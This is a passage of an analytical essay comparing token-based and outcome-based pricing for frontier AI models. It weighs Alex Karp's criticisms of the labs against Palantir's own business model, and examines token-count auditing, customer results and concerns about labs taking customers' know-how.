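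The lab also controls only part of the result. In the Alibaba trial, support agents followed the AI's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. A lab paid by results would have lost most of its income there because of decisions the customer's staff made. Payment by results would also weaken the customer's incentive to reorganise its work around the model. A company that pays by the token keeps the whole benefit of reorganising, but under Karp's terms it would do all the reorganising and keep 70% of the benefit.

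To check its share, a lab would also want to see the customer's costs and sales before and after the project, which the customer may want to keep secret. Karp also complains that the labs are stealing their customers' know-how, but Kahn points out that a lab that performed whole tasks for a customer would learn more about the customer's business than one that sold it tokens. He adds that customers usually outsource only work they consider outside their core business.

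Such contracts are still possible. According to Kahn, some consulting firms that sell AI services are starting to charge this way, and Palantir does too. But consultants work closely with a limited number of clients and can negotiate a baseline with each. A lab with millions of customers can't do that for most of them.

### Who pays when a project fails

Suppose an insurer wants to automate its claims letters. The project will save $5 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Either way, the insurer spends $0.5 million of staff time on it and the lab spends $0.2 million serving the tokens. The lab could charge $1 million for the tokens or take 30% of the savings.

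| Gain or loss, in millions of dollars | Token contract | Share-of-savings contract |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, if the project works | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Lab, if the project works | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Insurer, if the project fails | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Lab, if the project fails | +0.8 | −0.2 |

If the insurer pays by the token, the lab makes the same profit whether or not the project works, and the insurer bears the whole loss if it fails. If the lab is paid a share of the savings instead, a failed project loses it the money it spent running the model, though the insurer still loses the staff time.

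The two contracts are worth the same on average if the project has a two-thirds chance of success. If the chance is 90%, the lab earns an average of $1.15 million with a share and $0.8 million with tokens. Karp's argument is sensible in this respect, since a confident seller should want a share. But at 90% the insurer gains an average of $3 million with tokens and $2.65 million with a share, so if it is equally confident, it will insist on paying for tokens. A token contract may therefore mean that both sides expected the project to succeed and the buyer got the terms it wanted.

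Karp's inference is stronger when the seller knows more than the buyer. A used-car dealer who refuses to give any warranty probably knows something is wrong with the car. A lab knows more than an insurer about how often its model makes mistakes, and with thousands of customers it could absorb a few failures more easily than the insurer could absorb one. If the lab refused a share of the savings even when they were easy to measure and the insurer offered generous terms, the insurer would be right to worry. But the lab knows much less about the insurer's data, staff and backlog, and most projects fail or succeed partly because of those. A lab could therefore have complete faith in its model and still not want its payment to depend on the insurer's claims department.

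### What a seller gains from longer runs

Karp's argument about incentives is stronger. If the agent in the insurer's project uses twice as many tokens to do the same work, the lab's profit under the token contract rises from $0.8 million to $1.6 million. Under the share contract, the lab pays for the extra tokens itself, so its profit from a successful project falls from $1.3 million to $1.1 million.

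Kharazian made this criticism of Anthropic in May, when Ramp's data showed that the company had overtaken OpenAI in April in the share of businesses paying for its products. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported that he wrote that Anthropic's incentives were "misaligned with those of business customers" because it earned more by steering them to expensive models when cheaper ones would do. VentureBeat (2026) adds that another Ramp economist, Rafael Hajjar, found that an Anthropic model update would triple the token cost of any prompt containing an image. Ramp has an interest in this criticism because it sells tools for cutting AI bills, but the incentive comes from contracts that charge by the token.

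A lab with an incentive to sell unnecessary tokens may not act on it. In the spring, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and every plan had usage limits. A lab in that position gains little from using extra tokens on one customer's work, because it could sell the same computing power to someone else.

Customers could also switch to a competitor. VentureBeat describes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as easy to switch to and able to do many of the same jobs as Claude Code for less money, and Uber was already testing it. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices. Anthropic has also made it much cheaper for agents to reread cached text, which lowers the cost of the long runs it supposedly wants to encourage. These price cuts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs can charge what they like.

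However, customers kept moving to Anthropic in the spring even though its product cost more and, according to Kharazian, performed about the same. He suggested that choosing Claude had partly become a matter of identity. If so, competition was restraining prices less than one would expect, although buyers may also have seen differences that did not show up in benchmarks.

Competition also does little about settings that customers never change. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a seller that chooses both the price per token and how much reasoning its model does by default. More reasoning can improve the answer, but it costs more and takes longer. The user can accept the default, change it or leave. The default matters only when users value not having to choose, because if changing it takes no effort, every user who stays gets the amount of reasoning that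 suits them best.

That fits the complaint from Bain's Jue Wang that employees used Opus for everything, including emails. The employee choosing the model didn't pay the bill, so even the small effort of switching was enough to keep them on an expensive default. An employer can largely fix this by setting a cheaper default, as several companies SemiAnalysis spoke to did.

### Can buyers check the count?

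A customer can easily compare prices per token but often can't verify how many tokens it used. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some services show users only a short summary of the model's reasoning while charging for all of it. The hidden part can be many times longer than the answer.

Providers can overcharge even for visible text, because the same word can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer would receive the same word and couldn't prove that the count was false.

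Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if a provider prices each token separately and adds up the prices, there is only one way to remove this incentive. If two ways of dividing a text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the dearer one, so the price must depend only on the text. A token must therefore cost the same as the characters in it would cost separately:

Price of a text = sum over all characters of (number of times the character appears × its price)

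The simplest version is one price for every character. If tokens cost $20 per million and average four characters each, the equivalent is $5 per million characters. Charging this way would have stopped Anthropic's new tokenizer from raising customers' bills, since a document has the same number of characters however the software divides it. But providers' costs depend on tokens, so they would make more on some texts than on others. Buyers still couldn't check the charges for hidden reasoning, because they can't count characters they can't see, and they would still pay for answers that are longer than necessary.

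Competition can make dishonest counting more tempting. A provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn the same amount per answer while attracting more customers. Falling list prices therefore protect customers less than they seem to when nobody can check the count. A company that compares the total cost of a completed task won't be misled, because it will see that both providers charge the same amount.

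Researchers have proposed several audits to catch providers that misreport their tokens. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a trusted third party with access to the model can reliably detect such a provider after about 70 queries. But Hoque and colleagues tested three published audits, including a statistical one, and found that a dishonest provider could evade all three, largely because the audits rely on evidence the provider controls.

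*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that customers can run to find out whether a provider has secretly made a model's answers longer. The customer asks each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a nudge towards a longer answer. If the nudge makes little difference, the provider may already be lengthening the answers. In trials on four open-weight models, the test wrongly flagged honest services less than 2% of the time on average.

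Chen and colleagues then tried the test on 15 third-party services reselling access to OpenAI's GPT models, and it flagged seven. They say this isn't conclusive evidence that any provider was cheating. Six of the seven only just reached the threshold. All seven offered GPT-5.4 or a later model, while all four services offering the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, so newer models may simply respond less to a request for more detail. Running the test on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help to settle this.

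None of these studies found OpenAI or Anthropic overcharging anyone. They show that customers have to take much of the bill on trust, which is a fair complaint about token pricing. But a customer could be billed for too many tokens and still receive very valuable work.

### Where sellers charge for results

Outcome-based pricing means charging for a result instead of for usage. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, an investor's guide for start-ups, distinguishes it from charging for each completed task. An AI agent that answers a customer's complaint completes a task, but it achieves the outcome only if the answer solves the problem.

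Outcome-based pricing is still uncommon but spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. The 23% is a share of companies, so outcome-based contracts could account for a much larger or smaller share of revenue.

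Customer support is well suited to charging by result because cases are numerous, similar and quick to check. Intercom, which sells support software, charged $0.99 for each case its AI agent Fin resolved, although it expected to spend $1.21 on each one, evidently betting that its costs would fall. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, has said that the company "actually took a hit on each resolution at the start", but that Fin later reached margins typical of software. Intercom's price isn't a share of the customer's gain in Karp's sense, since a resolved case costs $0.99 whether it keeps a $50 customer or a $5 million one.

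Other sellers mix pricing methods. Salesforce sells its Agentforce agents by credits, conversations, users and resolutions, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026), while monday.com combines a fee per user with AI credits. In November, Zendesk announced pricing plans with no charge per user. Customers set an "Outcome Budget" and pay for eligible issues that the system resolves, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026). Zendesk decides whether each outcome is good and complete enough to count.

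That again lets the seller control the count, this time of resolutions. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, observes that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge by result but define a result differently. The definition can greatly change the bill. At Alibaba, 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days. If an AI agent had the same record over 10,000 chats at $0.99 each, a company would pay $9,900 if every finished chat counted as resolved, but only about $6,140 if a chat counted only when the customer didn't return with the same problem within three days. A seller paid this way has no reason to waste tokens, but it has a reason to prefer easy cases and to count customers who gave up as satisfied.

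The labs have begun to offer such terms too, despite Palantir's statement in June that token sellers "refuse to charge based on value". The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported at the end of August that OpenAI had in recent months let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support requests. *OpenAI cambia las reglas* (Luis A., 2026) describes the offer as a trial in which the work has to be done correctly. The offer may have begun before or after Karp's interview, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to risk some revenue on its models' performance where the results are easy to count.

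It is much harder to tell how the labs charge for larger projects in which they help a customer deploy AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in May that the company was "driving enterprise transformation at scale" in deals where customers don't pay by credit card. The labs and their customers negotiate these contracts privately, so outsiders can't see whether a lab bills for tokens, takes a share of the gains or does both.

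Programming, where businesses spend most of their tokens, doesn't have an equally convenient unit. A lab paid for each merged pull request would have an incentive to produce unneeded ones, just as an engineer on a token leaderboard has an incentive to waste tokens. Paying for each useful feature would be better, but the two sides would have to agree on which features were useful, and Uber's Macdonald couldn't yet link AI use to useful features at his own company.

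Outcome pricing doesn't eliminate token pricing. A software company that charges $0.99 per resolved case still has to run a model, and if it buys access from a lab, it will usually pay by the token. The software company, rather than its customers, pays for failed attempts and needlessly long answers, so it has good reason to limit them.

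## Does Palantir's alternative do better?

Palantir also depends on other companies' models. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $22 million, according to The Information, so it has little of its own money invested in any one model. But businesses could waste many of the tokens they buy directly from a lab and still do no better by buying from Palantir.

### From a customer's data to an approved action

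The main product in Palantir's alternative is its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects models to a customer's data and operations. According to Palantir's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), customers can use commercial, open-source or self-hosted models. AIP is built on an ontology, which combines the customer's data, the logic the customer uses to make decisions and the actions that people or software can take.

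Palantir also places its own forward deployed engineers (FDEs) with customers, and scorns competitors who copy the idea. "Only Palantir has FDEs; everyone else has sparkling sales engineers," Sankar said on an earnings call in August, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir*.

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical insurer claims $3,400 for a burst pipe. The policy, the customer's earlier claims and the plumber's invoice are in three separate systems. Palantir's software combines these records, and its ontology links the claim to the policy and the customer. The ontology also holds the insurer's rules, such as how to calculate the excess, and a list of permitted actions, such as paying a claim or asking for photographs.

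An agent then picks up the claim, with access only to the records that the claims handler may see. The model reads the plumber's report and concludes that the policy covers the damage. It calls a function to subtract the $500 excess, rather than doing the arithmetic itself, and proposes a payment of $2,900. The insurer requires a person to approve anything over $1,000, so the proposal goes to the handler with the evidence attached. Once the handler approves it, the software makes the payment through the finance system and logs the decision. If the handler changes the amount, the insurer keeps the correction and can use it to test or train models later.

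An employee who pasted the plumber's report into a chatbot would get a decent letter, but would still have to find the policy, calculate the excess, get approval and make the payment. A better model wouldn't remove those steps. As BTW Media argues, a lab can improve its model's reasoning without settling which actions a particular business has authorised.

However, the insurer doesn't need Palantir to connect a model to its systems. Its own programmers or a consultancy could write the connections and approval rules. Palantir says in the annual report that its main competition is customers' own software development. The fair comparison is therefore with a lab's model that somebody else has connected properly, because a chatbot on its own is too easy to beat.

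### Palantir's customers use tokens too

A customer who runs Claude inside AIP is still using Claude's tokens. On Palantir's earnings call in November, the day it published its results (Palantir, 2026), Sankar said that Anthropic's prospectus describes the insurer AIG's automated underwriting of complex commercial insurance, and that the entire workflow runs in AIP. Karp added that Palantir works "very effectively" with Anthropic at AIG. If the project is as successful as both suppliers suggest, a frontier lab's tokens are creating value there, which is awkward for Karp's claim. The case supports his view that implementation matters, but it doesn't show that AIG needed Palantir for it.

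In the design that Palantir and Nvidia announced on 29 June, a government agency runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models instead of the labs' models, on its own Nvidia hardware, cut off from outside networks. The agency can train the models further on its own data and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's software controls which data the models can access and records what they do.

In theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, the consultant Amit Eyal Govrin calls this the most complete design of its kind that a major vendor has shipped. Govrin has an interest in the idea because he sells advice on building such systems, but he also says the customer still depends on Palantir and Nvidia. Palantir's software is proprietary, so a customer that owns its model's weights still has to license everything around them, and the design uses Nvidia's chips throughout.

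Govrin also argues that running models on one's own hardware turns an open-ended token bill into a predictable cost. It does, but that cost can still be high. Suppose a server costs $20,000 a month, including electricity and staff. If it processes 20 billion tokens that month, each million costs $1. If it processes 2 billion, each million costs $10, because an idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one. Businesses on Ramp were paying OpenAI and Anthropic an average of about $0.63 per million tokens in late October. Owning the hardware makes most sense for a company that has heavy, steady use or can't let its data leave the building.

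### How Palantir charges

Kahn wrote that Palantir charges a percentage of the value its customers gain, as Karp wants the labs to do. Palantir's annual report describes a more conventional business that sells subscriptions, fixed-term software licences and professional services, generally on contracts of one to five years. The company usually records the revenue evenly over the contract, which would be an odd way to account for a fee that varied with each customer's savings. It has agreed "unique contractual, pricing, and payment arrangements" with some customers, but only in limited circumstances.

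Kahn may have meant that Palantir negotiates each fee based on what it thinks the software is worth to the customer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some customers were signing initial deals of $80 million to $96 million, which would fit that reading. But a seller who took a share of the gain, as Karp suggested, would earn nothing from a failed project, whereas a subscription is due whether or not the software saves any money. Many Palantir customers can cancel with notice, which limits their losses, but most of Anthropic's customers can also cut back at short notice.

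Palantir does take some risk at the start. It has often spent months on trial projects for little or no money, and some never led to a sale. By 2026, though, some customers were paying substantial sums for these trials, as four examples from the November call show.

| Customer | Price of pilot | Later contract, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
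| Global athletic company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home appliance company | $1 million | $3 million, then $15 million |
| Apparel company | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

A company that has run a pilot knows more about what it is buying than one that signs a large contract straight away. These four evidently liked the results of their pilots, although Palantir chose the examples and had no reason to pick pilots that failed. Paying by the token allows a much cheaper trial. At the prices worked out earlier, a business could have an agent attempt 1,000 coding tasks for about $670 in tokens, and stop if the results were poor. It would also need staff to set up the trial and judge the work, but it would not have to pay for a subscription.

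### Fast growth proves no more for Palantir than for the labs

Palantir's revenue rose 96% in the third quarter to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Sales to American businesses rose 148% to $984 million. Palantir's net revenue retention, which it calls net dollar retention, was 165%, up from the 139% MarketBeat reported for the end of 2025.

Anthropic has grown much faster than Palantir and has a retention of about 900%, though the two companies may calculate it differently. If Palantir's growth proves that its customers get value, then Anthropic's growth proves the same about its own customers. And if executives buy tokens because they are afraid of falling behind, they may buy Palantir's software for the same reason. Karp wrote in his November letter to investors that every industry "will either be remade or set briskly aside".

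Retention is also harder to interpret when leaving is difficult. "Once you go Palantir, you don't go back," Karp told analysts. Customers may stay because they are delighted, or because they have built so much of their business on the ontology that replacing it would be painful. International Policy Digest raises this question about England's National Health Service, which in 2023 awarded a consortium led by Palantir a data contract worth up to £330 million. The contract bars Palantir from selling the health service's data or training AI models on it, but that wouldn't help the service move to another supplier. A programmer can switch from Claude Code to Codex far more easily, so in this respect a lab's repeat sales are better evidence of satisfaction.

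The total value of the contracts Palantir signed in the third quarter grew much more slowly than its revenue, rising only 6% from a year earlier and 11% among American businesses. David Glazer, the chief financial officer, said several large deals were shorter than usual because customers were adopting the new products quickly. A one-year contract at $10 million a year adds $10 million to the total, while a three-year contract at the same annual price adds $30 million. If Glazer is right, many customers will have to decide fairly soon whether to renew, and their decisions will be better evidence of the products' value than the initial sales were.

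### Customer results

Palantir's own figures on what customers gained are more relevant than its sales. On the November call, Palantir reported several results for businesses using open-weight models with its software.

| Customer | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris, a defence contractor | Better performance and 95% lower costs, in preliminary results | The frontier model it had been using |
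| McCarthy Building Companies | 30,000 hours a year that it "will save" | Not stated |
| Tampa General, a hospital | 7% better model performance, with a 22-fold cut in response time | Not stated |
| Nvidia | Its smallest model beat its largest | Its own largest model |

L3Harris has the clearest baseline. It trained open models on its own data and, in less than 48 hours, had one that outperformed the frontier model. This is plausible because a small model trained for one narrow job can beat a much larger general one. But it's unclear from the result whether the 95% includes the cost of training, hardware and Palantir's fee. The comparison is also between two models, so it provides little evidence of what the ontology added.

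Savings on tokens alone would rarely pay for Palantir. The cheapest of the four annual contracts above costs $11.5 million. A customer that cut its token bill by 95% would recover that fee only if it had been spending at least about $12.1 million a year on tokens. Sankar told analysts that lower costs mattered less than the number of additional tasks that models could now do well enough to be worth using.

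McCarthy's 30,000 hours are only a forecast. They equal the work of about 15 full-time employees and, at a hypothetical $80 an hour, would be worth $2.4 million a year. That would be an excellent return on a $500,000 contract but a poor one on an $11.5 million contract.

In August, Sankar said that within 24 hours of installing Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, Palantir had found five production tasks on which the model outperformed frontier models without extra training. Five wins would be much more impressive out of six tasks than out of 500. Palantir also ran the test itself.

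Another difficulty is that customers usually come to Palantir thinking "what I have doesn't work now", as Karp said in November. A company's second attempt at an AI project will often go better than its first, whoever the supplier is, because the staff have learned from their mistakes and cleaned up some of the data. Anyone comparing the two attempts would credit Palantir with all of that improvement.

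None of these results is an independent comparison with direct use of a frontier model. To run one, the insurer could assign its claims at random to three systems. The first would be a frontier model that the insurer's own programmers connect to its records. The second would run the same model in AIP, and the third would run a specially trained Nemotron in AIP. Comparing the first two would show what Palantir's software adds, and comparing the last two would show the effect of changing the model. The insurer would have to give each system the same number of engineering hours, or it might measure the quality of Palantir's software less than its engineers' effort. It would then divide each system's total cost, including licences and staff, by the number of claims that system settled correctly.

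The nearest thing to this among the studies covered earlier is Writer's test of its own software, but that says nothing about Palantir's.

### Do the labs take their customers' know-how?

Karp counts the loss of a customer's alpha as part of the cost of using a frontier model. Even a small risk of that loss could matter a great deal. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on tokens, and using them carries a 1% chance each year of losing know-how worth $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the token bill. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year and the company can ignore it.

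A lab could take advantage of a customer's know-how by training its models on the customer's data. It could also learn from working with the customer that a market is attractive, and then enter it. Karp tends to treat these as the same thing, but the evidence for them is very different.

**Training on customers' data.** The leading labs state in their policies that they don't train on business customers' prompts or outputs unless the customer agrees, according to Kahn. OpenAI and Anthropic do use anonymised data to study how people use their models, but they leave out customers who reach the models through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, as most large companies do. Kahn found no evidence that the labs were taking customers' intellectual property in the way Karp suggested.

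In *Alex Karp was right*, Fish (2026) argues that the contracts have a gap. OpenAI promises not to use "Customer Content" to improve its services without permission, and defines the term as the customer's input and the model's output. Fish compares a model's hidden reasoning to the notes of a consultant who reads a confidential forecast, gives a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. If hidden reasoning counts as neither input nor output, the promise may not cover it.

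Fish has found an ambiguity that a large customer should ask its lawyers to remove, but he hasn't shown that a lab has exploited it. The ambiguity may be narrower than he thinks. If the hidden notes repeat figures from the customer's forecast, training on them would arguably count as training on the input, which the contract forbids. Fish runs a company whose software works without the cloud, so he also benefits if businesses worry about sending data to a lab.

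A lab can store a prompt for a while, for instance to investigate misuse, without training a model on it. Stored data can still leak, or a court may order the lab to hand it over. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer arrangements to retain nothing, but Fish notes that customers need separate approval for them, and says the arrangements don't guarantee that reasoning data is deleted.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a version of Karp's argument two weeks after the CNBC interview. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reported his warning that companies were "paying twice", once in money for tokens and again in the knowledge they hand over to make the models useful. He was especially concerned about corrections. When the insurer's claims handler reduces a payment because local plumbers overcharge for a certain repair, the correction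 reveals something competing insurers may not know. If a lab trained on it, every insurer using the model could benefit.

Nadella described a way for know-how to reach a model, but a lab that did this without permission would break the terms that Kahn and Fish describe. He proposed that companies keep their data in private learning environments and use software that lets them switch between models. Microsoft sells both, but it has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so his warning wasn't entirely in its interest.

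Palantir values the same information. Sankar described a system that continually trains models on a customer's "operational exhaust", and Nadella also used the word "exhaust". In Palantir's version, the customer keeps the trained weights. Artefact, paraphrasing Palantir's manifesto, calls them "distilled institutional memory". This is an advantage for a company whose corrections are valuable because it can use them to build a better model for itself, even if no lab would ever have misused them.

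**Entering a customer's market.** Karp has a stronger case here, at least for software companies. Anthropic worked with the design-software companies Figma and Canva on a design tool for Claude while its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on Figma's board. Figma then found that the tool competed with its own product much more directly than it had understood. It pulled out of the launch, and Krieger left the board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said at a private event that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications", according to Kahn's summary of a report by The Information.

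The dispute is about what Anthropic told Figma, and Field's account is one side of it. His account doesn't show that Anthropic trained a model on Figma's data. Figma was also a design partner. Design partners help a lab develop or test products, and they often let the lab see more of their work than ordinary customers do.

Kahn reports two weaker accusations from early investors in Palantir. Jason Calacanis alleged that Anthropic used data from Cursor, then a heavy user of Claude, to help develop Claude Code. Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that Anthropic had worked with Eli Lilly and other drug companies before announcing its own drug-development programme. Anthropic described the programme as a way to improve its scientific tools.

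Anthropic could have seen that AI coding was a good business from Cursor's rapidly growing token bill, without reading any prompts. Neither promising not to train on customers' data nor deleting it immediately protects against this. A software company could protect itself better by splitting its purchases among several labs or running an open-weight model, though a lab could still learn about a successful competitor from the news. Manufacturers have much less to fear. As Kahn says, Anthropic is unlikely to start building jumbo jets because Boeing uses Claude.

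Palantir also learns from its customers. Its annual report says that placing engineers with customers helps it find ideas for new products, and that it uses what it learns to bring "new use cases" to existing and potential customers. It is also building software for whole industries, including insurance and airlines. Palantir says it isn't in the business of collecting or selling data, but know-how can spread without any transfer of data. An insurer that worries about a lab learning how it prices risk should also ask what Palantir's engineers will take to their next assignment with a competing insurer.

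Some governments already apply Karp's argument to Palantir. The Next Web reports that France's foreign intelligence service replaced the company with a French supplier and that Germany's military has avoided working closely with Palantir, both amid concern about depending on an American company.

### What difference Karp's interest makes

Palantir makes money when companies decide that a lab's model isn't enough by itself. Karp would also benefit if investors lost confidence in the labs. A friend of Kahn's in finance suggested that large investors might sell Palantir shares to buy into OpenAI and Anthropic when they go public.

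This makes Karp's claim weak evidence, because he would probably say much the same whether or not it was true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that most large companies are getting a poor return from the labs. Suppose also that Karp is 95% likely to complain about it on television if they are, and 85% likely to if they aren't. Hearing him complain should raise that person's estimate only to about 53%. Now suppose a finance director with nothing to sell is 60% likely to complain if returns are poor and 10% likely to if they are good. Hearing that complaint instead should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

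But the figure is at least 50% in both cases. Karp's commercial interest is a reason to look for better evidence, but not to think that the labs' customers are happy. The same goes for the labs when they say their products are worth the money.

By the same reasoning, Palantir's executives are most informative when they say something that doesn't help them. Sankar told analysts in November that a company can make its workers more productive and still get no return, because the return depends on the whole workflow. That argument helps sell AIP, but he made an exception for programming, where he said the individual worker is the workflow and the labs have "perfect product market fit". This is a large exception, because engineering teams do most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

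Karp made a similar concession on the same call. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir were among the very few companies for which "you can actually make a claim that there is some value creation". Minutes later he told an analyst that "the other stuff is not working", and said customers were tired of, among other things, companies that resell tokens.
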